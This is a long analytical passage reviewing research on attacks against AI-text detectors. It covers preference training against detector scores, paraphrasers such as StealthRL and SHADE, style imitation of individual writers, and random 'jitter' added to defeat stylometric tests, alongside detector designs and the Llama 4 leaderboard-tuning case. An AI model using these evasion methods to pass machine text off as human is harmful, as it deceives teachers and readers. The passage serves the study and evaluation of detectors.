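| Detector | AUROC before training | AUROC after training against it |
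|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's larger RoBERTa classifier | .84 | .63 |
| OpenAI's smaller RoBERTa classifier | .78 | .53 |
| Average log probability | .69 | .32 |
| Average log rank | .75 | .61 |
| DetectGPT | .81 | .47 |
| DetectLLM (similar to DetectGPT, but using ranks) | .82 | .61 |
| Originality | .99 | .62 |
| Sapling | .75 | .74 |
| Winston | .53 | .20 |

The last three are commercial products, and only Originality was a strong detector before any training. Winston and GPTZero (.57) were both close to chance, which fits the later finding that commercial detectors tend to miss text from base models. The result for GPTZero after training is unclear, because the paper gives .57 in one place and .16 in another.

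The method also worked on chat models. In a test on essays, the larger RoBERTa classifier's AUROC fell from .83 to .26 when the training pairs were essays, and to .43 when they were answers to general instructions. An attacker would therefore not need new training data for every kind of writing. Doubling the text length raised the detector's AUROC from .84 to .92 on text from the original base model, but only from .63 to .67 on text from the trained one.

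In a test on creative writing, Originality caught 89% of a chat model's stories before training, 32% after one round and 23% after a second. These figures are for a false positive rate of 1%, which a school might accept. The AUROC was still .71 after the second round, which makes the decline look less severe.

### The cost in quality

The writing suffers more when the drift penalty is weak. When Nicks and colleagues trained a model against GPTZero with a very low penalty, the detector's AUROC fell to .06, but the text stopped making sense. One continuation of a neuroscience abstract described how "two 'lost' British Army battalions at Singapore fell foul of Zener Cards". With a stronger penalty, the continuation stayed on the abstract's subject.

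With a moderate penalty the damage was small. After training against the larger RoBERTa classifier, the model's perplexity on human web text rose from 8.7 to 9.0. It could still predict ordinary prose, although perplexity is weak evidence of how well it wrote. GPT-4 judged the trained model's output more fluent than the original model's 52% of the time. In a separate test, two people read each of 182 pairs of texts, and 61% of their choices favoured the original model over one trained against Originality. The two tests used different trained models, but they suggest that a language model's judgement is a poor substitute for human readers' when checking whether evading detectors has made the prose worse.

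### Which detectors fail together

Training against one detector often weakened others, mostly ones that worked in a similar way. Training a model against the larger RoBERTa classifier also lowered the smaller one's AUROC from .78 to .55, while DetectGPT's stayed at .81. Among the commercial detectors, Originality, which also uses a classifier similar to RoBERTa, fell from .99 to .69. The other three changed by .07 or less, and two of them rose.

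Nicks and colleagues noticed that training a model against the detectors that were hardest to beat was the most useful for evading detectors in general. Training against log probability lowered that test's AUROC to .32, but the median across the six non-commercial detectors only fell from .80 to .74. Training against the larger RoBERTa classifier lowered that classifier's AUROC only to .63, but the median fell to .65. They suggest that a strong detector uses features that other accurate detectors also use. The pattern comes from only a few detectors, and DetectGPT does not fit it.

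Nicks and colleagues considered three defences. AI companies could restrict customers' ability to train their models, but detector makers don't control that, and anyone can train an open model. Detector makers could sell only to trusted institutions, but they would lose customers. Or detectors could return only a verdict of "AI" or "human". That would make the training less efficient, but it would also hide how confident the detector was, which somebody deciding a student's case needs to know. The whole attack cost a few hundred dollars, and Nicks and colleagues argued that anyone could put a new detector through the same process. They advised schools and others to stop relying on detectors.

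*Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) extended the result to newer models, Llama and Gemma. Preference training shifted the models' writing style, and detector performance fell by an average of 5 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of text. MAGE, a classifier that was among the best detectors, caught 99% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 5% before the training, but fewer than 20% afterward.

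### A detector based on style

The argument that any new detector will fail in the same way assumes that the detector relies on something training can easily change. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews tested this assumption in *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style* (2025), using StyleDetect, a detector all three had helped develop. StyleDetect represents each text's writing style as a list of numbers, compares that list with those of a few known machine texts, and gives a high score if they are similar.

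Researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small chat model, to write replies to Reddit comments, once with Fast-DetectGPT's scores as the reward and once with StyleDetect's. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

| Model | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .72 | .70 | .96 |
| Trained against Fast-DetectGPT | .18 | .17 | .95 |
| Trained against StyleDetect | .82 | .78 | .95 |

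Training against Fast-DetectGPT also defeated Binoculars, which was not used in the training, but it made almost no difference to StyleDetect. An AUROC of .18 is far from chance, so the two groups of text are still quite easy to separate. Somebody who knew about the training could reverse the verdicts and get .82, but a teacher has no way of knowing whether to reverse them.

Before training, the model answered a comment about *Game of Thrones* with "I know, right? The suspense was killing me!" After training against Fast-DetectGPT, it wrote in clipped phrases with fewer small words and ended its reply with "A testament to George R.R. Martin's captivating narrative." The wording was less predictable, but few readers would take that sentence for a Reddit comment.

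Training against StyleDetect itself also failed. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute this to the variety of human styles. If one person writes only in capitals and another only in lower case, a model can't move towards both. The training method may also have contributed, because preference training strengthens differences that already exist between two answers from the same model. If both answers have the model's usual style, choosing between them teaches it little about any other.

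### Imitating one writer at a time

Rivera Soto and colleagues then looked for an attack that would also work on style. They trained a model on Reddit comments to rewrite a machine text in one person's style, keeping its meaning, given a few samples of that person's writing. This avoids the conflict between styles because the model has only one target at a time. They then used preference training against a detector built to recognise the model's output. The resulting attack is close to the harder one that Sadasivan and colleagues had expected, in which a model learns to write like particular people.

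None of the detectors tested, including StyleDetect, was reliable when judging a single short text. The rewriting kept most of the meaning, though somewhat less than an ordinary paraphrase did. It also copied people's mistakes. After rewriting, a tidy machine-written blender review contained "consistancy" and "there kitchen appliances", and a reflective blog post was entirely in capitals.

The attack weakened when detectors could average their scores over several texts from the same source, as the theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues would predict. On Reddit comments, it kept working until detectors had about 50 texts, whereas five were enough to expose the model trained against Fast-DetectGPT. Five were also enough for the rewritten blog posts, which are more formal than the Reddit comments the rewriting model had learned from. In a 2026 revision of the study, Rivera Soto and colleagues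 repeated the test on text from newer models, using a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 1%. The best detector scored .59 on one blog post, .87 on five and .98 on ten, but only .68 on ten Reddit comments. In a separate test on essays, it scored either 1.0 or .74 on five paragraphs, depending on how the attacker applied the rewriting.

### AURA

The first version of the study introduced a measure called AURA, which summarises how close a source of machine text is to human writing. It starts from the formula that Chakraborty and colleagues gave for the number of texts needed to reach a certain AUROC at a given total variation distance, or TV. Rivera Soto and colleagues ran the formula backwards. They measured the AUROC that a detector reached with *n* texts, $\varepsilon_n$, worked out the corresponding TV and subtracted it from 1 to estimate how much the two distributions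 overlap:

$$S(n,\varepsilon_n) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{2}{1-\varepsilon_n}}$$

If a detector still does no better than chance after 50 texts, *S* is .83, and if its AUROC is .95 by then, *S* is .73. The difference is small because *S* falls sharply only when detection is nearly perfect. AURA is the area under the curve of *S* for sample sizes from 1 to 200, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high AURA means that the machine text is hard for the detector to distinguish from human text even with many samples.

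The style-imitating attack scored .78 against both trained classifiers and StyleDetect, and .27 against tests based on word probabilities. Every other attack scored zero against StyleDetect. The model trained against Fast-DetectGPT scored only .01 against the probability tests, because simple tests based on word ranks, like the one in GLTR, could still detect its text.

Rivera Soto and colleagues interpret *S* as the maximum possible overlap, but the true overlap can be higher. The original formula gives a number of texts that should be enough, and a good detector may need fewer. For the Twitter bot in the previous section, TV is .1, so the true overlap is .9. About 74 posts are enough for an AUROC of .9, which gives an *S* of only .80. AURA can still rank attacks tested with the same detectors and sample sizes. The revised version of the study, retitled *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors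 Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, drops AURA and reports detection at each sample size.

### StealthRL and its held-out detectors

By 2026 researchers were using detector scores directly as rewards, which Nicks and colleagues had tried earlier with poor results. The newer training methods generate a group of texts for each prompt and reward each one based on how its score compares with the group's average. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) used such a method to train a paraphrasing model against two detectors, OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier and Fast-DetectGPT, with a smaller reward for staying close to the original meaning. They kept two other detectors, Binoculars and MAGE, out of training to see whether the model could evade them too.

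The test used 14,656 machine texts, with thresholds set on 15,310 human texts to give a false positive rate of 1%.

| Held-out detector | Machine texts caught, unaltered | After an ordinary paraphrase | After StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |

An ordinary paraphrase already lowered both figures, so only part of the drop comes from the training. Binoculars was also weak from the start, perhaps because Ranganath and Ramesh ran it with two small GPT-2 models. The MAGE result is more impressive and again shows how much the threshold matters. MAGE's AUROC after the attack was still .89, so it usually ranked machine texts above human ones, but very few machine texts scored high enough to be flagged.

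The rewritten text might pass the detector, but the rewriting badly damaged its quality and meaning. A language model rated its quality at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary paraphrase. Another automatic test, of whether the original and the rewritten text each imply the other, gave a score of .32, compared with .97 for the paraphrase.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to control this damage. StealthRL adds evasion and meaning together with fixed weights, so a large gain in evasion can pay for a large loss of meaning. Wang and colleagues set a floor instead:

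$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{det}}(y)\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{sem}}(x,y)\right] \ge \tau$$

Here $r_{\text{det}}$ is one minus the detector's score, $r_{\text{sem}}$ measures how similar in meaning the rewritten text *y* is to the original *x*, and *τ* is the lowest average similarity allowed. During training, the weight on $r_{\text{sem}}$ rises when the average similarity is below *τ* and falls when it is above.

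When training required an average similarity of at least .85, 72.5% of the rewritten texts passed the MAGE detector at its usual threshold, and the average similarity was .857. Training for evasion alone got 89.5% through, but the average similarity was only .798. Because the minimum applied only to the average, individual texts could fall below it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity score, which compares words in context, is a proxy for meaning.

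They also tested StealthRL's output on RADAR, a detector trained in competition with a paraphrasing model. RADAR missed 28% of the unaltered machine texts but only 1% of those that StealthRL had rewritten. The same rewriting got 99% of the texts past Binoculars. StealthRL had therefore removed the signs that some detectors look for while adding signs that another could use, rather than making its text more human in general. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one model against MAGE and another against RADAR, then tested both on the same collection of texts. The model trained against MAGE got 86% of its texts past MAGE and 65% past RADAR, while the one trained against RADAR got 19% past MAGE and 95% past RADAR.

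### SHADE and simpler text

In the Voight-Kampff task, a research competition, teams try to generate text that unseen detectors will classify as human. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) describe their entry, SHADE, in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*. They had no access to the official detectors, so they built a substitute modelled on one of the previous year's best detectors and used one minus its score as the reward for a small Llama model. The substitute was a proxy for the official detectors, which were themselves a proxy for the goal of human-like writing.

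| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that the substitute labelled human | 1 of 66 | 65 of 66 |
| Average length in words | 551 | 374 |
| Different words as a share of all words | .48 | .41 |
| Share of three-word sequences that repeat | 4% | 11% |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 42 | 53 |

The 65 successes came from letting the model try several times and keeping a version that the substitute accepted. With one attempt per prompt, the model passed 39 times out of 66, still far more often than before.

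The trained model wrote shorter, simpler and more repetitive texts. The drop in vocabulary variety is larger than it looks, because shorter texts usually contain a higher share of different words. The average sentence grew from about 25 words to 27, so the texts must be easier to read mainly because their words are shorter. In the datasets that Bevendorff and colleagues compared, people also used shorter words than models did, so SHADE may have moved towards human writing in this respect. But most models in those datasets already had a less varied vocabulary than people, and training reduced SHADE's variety further. Another version of SHADE kept its texts at their original length and still passed 53 times out of 66, also with easier and less varied language.

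The model could have done all this without learning how people write. The reward depended only on the substitute detector's score, so only the drift penalty discouraged the model from leaving out detail or repeating phrases. When Tommasel and Rodriguez removed that penalty and retrained the whole model, it produced the same token over and over. They did not compare the texts with human answers to the same prompts or ask readers to judge them, so the study does not establish how human the writing seemed or whether it became more so. The official detectors offer a partial check. SHADE's two entries came sixth and seventh there, which suggests only modest progress, although its success rate against its own detector had risen from 1 in 66 to 65 in 66.

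### A detector company attacks its own product

*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, January 2025) reports that a classifier trained partly on text from humanizers still worked against a model trained to evade it. All three authors work for Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection. To test the classifier, they collected humanizer outputs that it had wrongly labelled human and paired each one with the machine text it came from. They then trained GPT-4o on these pairs so that it would learn to rewrite machine text in ways that had already evaded the classifier.

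At its default threshold, the classifier still caught 93.2% of 2,000 new machine-written essays after they were rewritten. It caught all of them at a threshold with a 5% false positive rate. The rewriting also made the prose worse, and GPT-4o preferred the rewritten version to the original only 14% of the time.

This attack was milder than the earlier one by Nicks and colleagues, who had the detector compare a model's own outputs, which showed the model which habits to drop. Masrour and colleagues trained their model in a single round to imitate other tools' texts that had evaded the detector, and the detector never scored the new model's output during training. They chose this method because they think it is closer to how companies build humanizers. The classifier missed few humanized texts, so the model probably had few examples to learn from. A second round, using the rewritten essays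 that got past the detector, would have been a harder test. In the creative writing experiment, a second round had cut Originality's catch rate from 32% to 23%.

The detectors also differ. Masrour and colleagues built theirs on a 12-billion-parameter language model and trained it on text from many recent assistants and humanizers, while OpenAI trained its RoBERTa classifiers on GPT-2 output. A detector with more varied training may well be harder to beat, and StyleDetect's results show that some features survive training that removes others.

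The different thresholds make the comparison even harder. In the same study, the classifier's default setting flagged 3.4% of human essays, and a setting that flagged fewer could have caught at most 93.2% of the rewritten texts. Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 3.4% was enough to let the other 6.8% through. Masrour and colleagues do not say how many would pass at 1%, the rate used in the tests of StealthRL and in the creative writing experiment.

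The company also designed the attack and had a commercial interest in the result. It deserves some credit for publishing an attack on its own product and reporting that some essays evaded detection. But the experiment, which Masrour and colleagues call a proof of concept, shows only that the classifier withstood one round of imitation. It did not test preference training or repeated rewards based on the classifier's own scores, the methods that weakened detectors most elsewhere.

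## Jitter: random variation added to defeat stylometric tests

All the attacks in the previous section involved training a model. An attacker could instead leave the model unchanged and add random variation, or jitter, to whatever feature a test measures. ("Jitter" is a description here, not the name of an established method.) The obvious targets are tests based on the common claim that machine prose is too even, with sentences of similar length and few surprising words. GPTZero's burstiness score was an early test of this kind, and newer ones measure the same evenness in surprisal.

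### DivEye

*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, the paper in which Basani and Chen describe DivEye, connects the evenness of machine prose with a hypothesis from linguistics called uniform information density. The hypothesis is that efficient speakers spread information evenly over what they say. Real speakers do this only roughly, and Basani and Chen think models come too close to the ideal. In a small check, they used GPT-2 to measure surprisal in 200 human essays and 200 GPT-4 Turbo essays on comparable topics. The machine essays had lower average surprisal, and it varied less within each essay.

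DivEye reduces a text to nine numbers. Four of them ignore the order of the words: the mean and variance of surprisal, its skewness (whether there is a long tail of very surprising words) and its kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). The other five come from the changes between one word and the next, and from the changes in those changes:

$$\Delta S_t = S_t - S_{t-1}, \qquad \Delta^2 S_t = \Delta S_t - \Delta S_{t-1}$$

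DivEye computes the mean and variance of the first series. It computes the variance, entropy (how irregular the values are) and autocorrelation (whether each value helps predict the next) of the second.

Suppose the words in one short passage have surprisals of 1, 1, 5 and 5 bits, and those in another have 1, 5, 1 and 5. Both passages contain the same values, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 5.3, so no test that ignores order can separate them. But the changes from word to word are 0, 4 and 0 in the first passage and 4, −4 and 4 in the second, with variances of 5.3 and 21.3. The mean change is less useful because the surprisals of all but the first and last words cancel.

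A small classifier, trained on labelled texts, uses the nine numbers to judge whether a text is human or machine-written. On RAID, a benchmark with text from 12 models, DivEye caught 93.6% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 79% for Binoculars. It caught 80.5% when the texts had been disguised by paraphrasing, misspellings and similar changes. It did less well on the part of the MAGE benchmark that mixes many subjects and models, where its AUROC was .88 and it labelled 26% of the human texts as machine-written. By one measure of feature importance, the five numbers that depend on order accounted for about 63% of the classifier's decisions.

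### Volatility in the second half

In *When AI Settles Down*, Sun, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured surprisal in more than 120,000 human and machine texts. They found that it fluctuates less as a text goes on in both kinds, but that the fluctuations shrink faster in machine texts. On EvoBench, a benchmark covering 29 versions of models from seven families, the average change in surprisal from one token to the next fell by 9.6% from the first half to the second in human texts and by 27.1% in machine texts. In the second half, the machine figure was 32% below the human one on EvoBench and 24% below it on MAGE.

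The detector they built from this needs no training. It uses two measurements, both from the second half of a text with *n* tokens:

$$\mathrm{DD} = \mathrm{Std}\{\,|s_i - s_{i-1}| : i > n/2\,\}, \qquad \mathrm{LV} = \mathrm{Mean}\{\,\ell_i : i > n/2\,\}$$

Here $s_i$ is the surprisal of token *i*, and $\ell_i$ is the standard deviation of surprisal in a window of about 20 tokens around it. DD measures how uneven the jumps in surprisal are, and LV measures how much surprisal varies locally. The score is −(DD + LV), so steadier text scores higher, which means more machine-like.

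| Part of the text used | AUROC on EvoBench | AUROC on MAGE |
|---|---|---|
| First half | .64 | .68 |
| Whole text | .77 | .70 |
| Second half | .83 | .72 |

On MAGE, the choice of half made little difference. The method also needs long texts. Nearly all the EvoBench sources where its AUROC fell below .70 had texts of fewer than 100 tokens. DivEye scored .74 in the same EvoBench comparison.

Sun and colleagues think the effect is built into the way language models write. As the context grows, the model's predictions sharpen, so its later words are less surprising. But their own figures for newer models make it risky to generalise. In the second half of texts by DeepSeek-V3, the average change in surprisal was 31% below the human level. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, it was only 5% below. Both models write one token at a time and share a base model,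 so the difference probably comes from post-training.

### An invented example

Jitter is easiest to explain with sentence length. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human and model sentences both average 18 words, but the standard deviation is 9 for humans and 4 for the model. A detector that measures the spread would work well.

Now suppose that a program splits and joins the model's sentences so as to add a random amount to each length, positive or negative, averaging zero. If the amounts are independent of the original lengths, the variances add, so the noise needs a standard deviation of

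$$\sqrt{9^2 - 4^2} = \sqrt{65} \approx 8.1$$

The machine sentences now have the same average and spread as the human ones, and the detector can do no better than guess.

Adding independent noise to sentence lengths also weakens the correlation between neighbouring sentences. Suppose that the lengths of neighbouring sentences have a correlation of .3 in both human and machine text, so a long sentence tends to sit beside another long one. Before the noise is added, a test of this correlation can't distinguish the two. The noise raises the variance of the machine lengths from 16 to 81 but leaves the covariance between neighbours at .3 × 16 = 4.8. The machine text's correlation therefore falls to 4.8/81, or about .06, while the human text's stays at .3.

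| | Average length | Standard deviation | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 18 | 9 | .3 |
| Machine text | 18 | 4 | .3 |
| With independent noise | 18 | 9 | .06 |
| With correlated noise | 18 | 9 | .3 |

The noise that defeated one test created evidence that a second test can use, and this evidence is more reliable in longer texts. A correlation estimated from 40 sentences has a typical error of about .15, so the second test would have an AUROC of roughly .86 on an essay of that length. With 400 sentences, it would hardly ever be wrong.

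An attacker who knew about the second test could defeat it too, by choosing noise whose neighbouring values also have a correlation of .3. The detector's maker could then compare the lengths of sentences two apart, or check the shape of the distribution. Human sentence lengths usually have a long tail of very long sentences, which symmetric noise would not reproduce, and noise this large would sometimes produce negative lengths. The detector could also compare length with content, since a writer may follow a difficult explanation with a short sentence stating its point, whereas random splitting puts short sentences anywhere.

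### One statistic and the joint distribution

Matching features one at a time can leave a large difference in how often they occur together. Suppose half of all sentences are short and half contain a surprising word, in both human and machine text. In the machine text the two features are independent, so 25% of sentences have both. People put their surprising words mostly in short sentences, and 40% of their sentences have both. Neither feature alone can distinguish human from machine text, but the total variation distance for the two features together is 0.3, which is enough for a good detector if it can examine enough sentences.

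To evade every test, an attacker would have to make the machine write as people do, so that each combination of features in a whole text is as probable as it is in human writing (the same joint distribution).

Real writing has the kind of order that independent noise would destroy. *Robustness of sentence length measures in written texts* (2018) measured the Hurst exponent of sentence lengths in books. An exponent of .5 means no long-range pattern, and a higher one means that long sentences cluster over long stretches. The books had exponents close to .8. Shuffling the sentence lengths lowered the exponent to about .5, although it left the average, the spread and every other statistic that doesn't depend on order unchanged.

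Order also matters in how a text's subject develops. *Scale-Dependent Semantic Dynamics Revealed by Allan Deviation* (2026) tracked changes in meaning from sentence to sentence. In human texts, the pattern of the early sentences lasted until about sentence 37. In texts from four language models, it broke down between sentences 13 and 26, apparently because the models settled on one core idea sooner, which varying sentence length would not change.

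### Sampling settings

The simplest way to add randomness to machine text is to change how the program draws its words. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida tested this in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. They took 2,000 human texts from RAID and used a small Llama base model to generate a counterpart to each under 37 settings. They ran Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on the results, both with reference models from the same family as the Llama model, which should favour the detectors.

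| Temperature | Perplexity of the text | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | .99 | .95 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | .94 | .87 |
| 1.1 | 612 | .02 | .37 |
| 1.3 | 14,476 | .002 | .17 |

The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3. As the temperature rose from 0.9 to 1.1, Binoculars went from nearly always ranking the machine text as more machine-like to nearly always ranking it as more human. Both detectors treat surprising text as human, and at 1.1 the machine text was far more surprising than the human texts.

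As with the model trained against Fast-DetectGPT, the scores are still well separated but in the wrong order, so a second threshold that flagged abnormally high scores would catch these texts. A reader would catch them too, since Dubois and colleagues describe the output at these temperatures as nonsensical. A repetition penalty, a setting that makes a word less likely once it has appeared, caused a more serious failure. Even the mildest penalty they tried lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC to .44. The human and machine scores were thoroughly mixed, so moving the threshold would not help.

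Trained classifiers did better when their training data was varied. A RoBERTa classifier trained only on text generated at temperatures below 1 was right 63% of the time on text generated at temperatures above 1. When the training set included all the settings, accuracy was at least 95% on each. But that classifier had overfitted to the human texts in its training set. Replacing the human test texts with news articles from another source cut its average accuracy to 72%, even though its training set had included news.

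### Too smooth or too random

In *The Information Theory Behind Why AI Writing Sucks* (2026), a guest post on the blog of the detector company Pangram, science-fiction editor Joe Stech argues that turning up the temperature takes machine prose from "suspiciously smooth" to "suspiciously random" without making it human at any point in between. Good writers break their own patterns at particular moments and for particular reasons, while a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common everywhere. Asking a model to imitate an author fails in a similar way, according to Stech, because the model moves towards the author's average style without reproducing how that style varies.

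Stech blames post-training for the smoothness. One rater might give an unusual piece 5 out of 5 and another 2, for an average of 3.5. A bland piece that gets 4 from both has a higher average, so training favours blandness. This is plausible, but Stech offers no measurements, and Pangram has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI prose will stay detectable for a long time.

The sampling study by Dubois and colleagues contradicts the literal claim. They measured vocabulary as the average number of words a text runs before the share of different words drops below 0.72. The average was 95 for human text. For machine text it was 70 at a temperature of 0.9, 121 at 1.0 and 685 at 1.1, so it passed the human level between 0.9 and 1.0, as did perplexity.

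Text can match the human value of a statistic and still differ from human writing, however, and here the study supports Stech. Under one of the 37 settings, the vocabulary figure was 93 and the perplexity 17, both close to human. Binoculars still had an AUROC of .77 on those texts, and the classifier trained on a mixture of settings still had an accuracy of at least 95%.

Dubois and colleagues used a base model, so the comparison is not entirely fair to Stech, whose argument is about assistants. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) provide a better test in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. They built a simple classifier from 14 features of style and tried it on text from an instruction-tuned Llama model at three temperatures. Its accuracy was 82.2% at 0.3, 80.7% at 0.7 and 79.5% at 1.0, so more randomness made the assistant's text only slightly harder to detect.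 Vocabulary variety was the most informative feature at every temperature.

### Does burstiness still work?

People still repeat the claim that AI text has low burstiness. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) repeats it as background and measures burstiness as the standard deviation of sentence length divided by the average length. GPTZero's early formula rises and falls with this ratio, so both measures rank texts in the same order.

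*The folk signals, measured* (August 2026) is the largest recent measurement, and it was published by Opace, a vendor that offers AI content tools and has its own detection model. It paired 5,935 machine texts with human texts of similar length and type, and burstiness gave an AUROC of .521. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, burstiness caught 2.5% of the machine texts. The machine sentences varied slightly more than the human ones, the opposite of what the test assumes. The result varied by source, and the AUROC exceeded .65 in 11 of 33 comparisons between a particular model maker and a particular kind of human text.

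Academic figures suggest the same for ordinary language models. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compared human-written research abstracts with abstracts by Llama and LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in a whole text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

| Source of the abstracts | Average burstiness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | .334 | .110 |
| Llama, writing new abstracts | .307 | .152 |
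| Llama, rephrasing human ones | .244 | .116 |
| LLaDA, writing new abstracts | .184 | .076 |

If the values are roughly normally distributed, these figures imply an AUROC of about .56 for Llama's new abstracts, .71 for its rephrased ones and .87 for LLaDA's. So burstiness is nearly useless for detecting text that an ordinary model writes from scratch, at least in this genre, but it may still help with other kinds of models or uses.

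Burstiness barely helps to identify machine-written text, but it does help predict which people will be wrongly accused of using AI. Among 4,184 human texts, Opace found that those with more evenly paced sentences tended to get higher, more machine-like scores from its own detection model. The correlation between burstiness and score was modest, at −.26.

Surprisal has lasted better than sentence length as a test. On 600 human and 600 machine texts, Opace's AUROC was .77 for the kurtosis of surprisal and .72 for average surprisal, which supports DivEye's premise that variation is more informative than the average. But the machine texts had higher average surprisal under GPT-2 than the human ones, the opposite of what the early detectors assumed. Even kurtosis caught only 10% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

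Machine prose now has a more varied vocabulary than human prose. Shan and colleagues compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 from eight models and found that the machine texts' average share of different words was two standard deviations higher. Their classifier was right 91.7% of the time, and sentence length contributed little to it. Opace found that neighbouring sentences shared 6.3% of their content words in the typical human text and 2.1% in the typical machine one. Models tend to switch to a synonym where people would repeat a term. Jitter in word choice would widen this difference.

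Machine-written texts also still differ too little from one another. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when three current models rewrote people's personal narratives, Claude Sonnet reduced the variation between texts in 78% of 58 features of style, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74% and GPT-5.4 in 60%. Some reduction occurred even when the model was told to preserve the writer's voice.

*Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared 412 people's writing over time with 1,236 sequences of texts from three models. A classifier separated the two groups well using how much each writer's style varied from text to text, and average sentence length was its strongest feature. Its AUROC was still above .94 without any length or readability features. The noise in the invented example would not help against this classifier, because it averages zero. Sentence length would vary more within each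 essay, but the average would stay close to 18 words in every essay, whereas a person's average drifts.

### A prediction about the labs

In a September 2023 post, *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier doubted that detectors would win the arms race. One reader, Clive Robinson, replied that even bland human prose has "small occasional cracks/defects" where the writer's own style shows, and that language models lacked them. Robinson expected OpenAI and others to start adding such flaws, and thought this would probably make the models state more falsehoods.

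There is no public evidence that any lab has added random variation to defeat stylometric tests. Opace thinks burstiness worked as a measure on the models of 2022 but has stopped working since. Jitter could explain the weak burstiness results, but developers have changed almost everything about their models in those years, and they could have varied the sentences simply to improve the prose.

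## 2024 to 2026: how labs tune models to public scores for writing

A lab can change how its models write without using a detector, by tuning them to one of several public measures of how much people like the prose. The most influential is LMArena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The research group LMSYS launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it is now called Arena. The ranking covers every kind of request, from poems to code, but it provides the best-documented case of a lab tuning a model's style to a public score.

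### Llama 4

LMArena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players in games and sports. Each model *i* has a strength $\pi_i$, and the chance that it beats model *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The published score is a logarithm of this strength. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

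In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The announcement, quoted in Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had released. Sean Goedecke's *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* reports that the tuned version ranked second and the released one 32nd. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the tuned version's contests, and according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

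LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a model customised "to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Meta told the press that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised entries and that the entry's name included "Experimental". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

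A large lab tuned a model's style to a public score, but the tuning gave the model more of the habits that readers associate with chatbots. It would therefore do little to help anyone pass off the model's answers as their own.

### The best of 27 variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million LMArena contests involving 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants under anonymous labels and could choose which result to publish. Meta had 27 variants on the site in the month before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor whose models had appeared in the ranking.

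Choosing the best result of several variants raises the score even if the variants are equally good. Each measured score includes random error because only a limited number of people have voted. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations too high. With 27 independent variants, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.977^{27}$, or about 46%.

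| Equally good variants tested | Expected error of the highest score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If these are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points. Chance alone would then separate two copies by about 12 points on average, so the 17-point gap was not unusual. The best of 27 such copies would score about 22 points too high.

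Arena disputed much of the study. It said that the two scores were within normal statistical error, which is true but doesn't address the complaint, because a company that can choose between them benefits from the error. Its stronger objection was that the gains are small. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, so 27 variants would add about 10. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, with roughly 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 in another.

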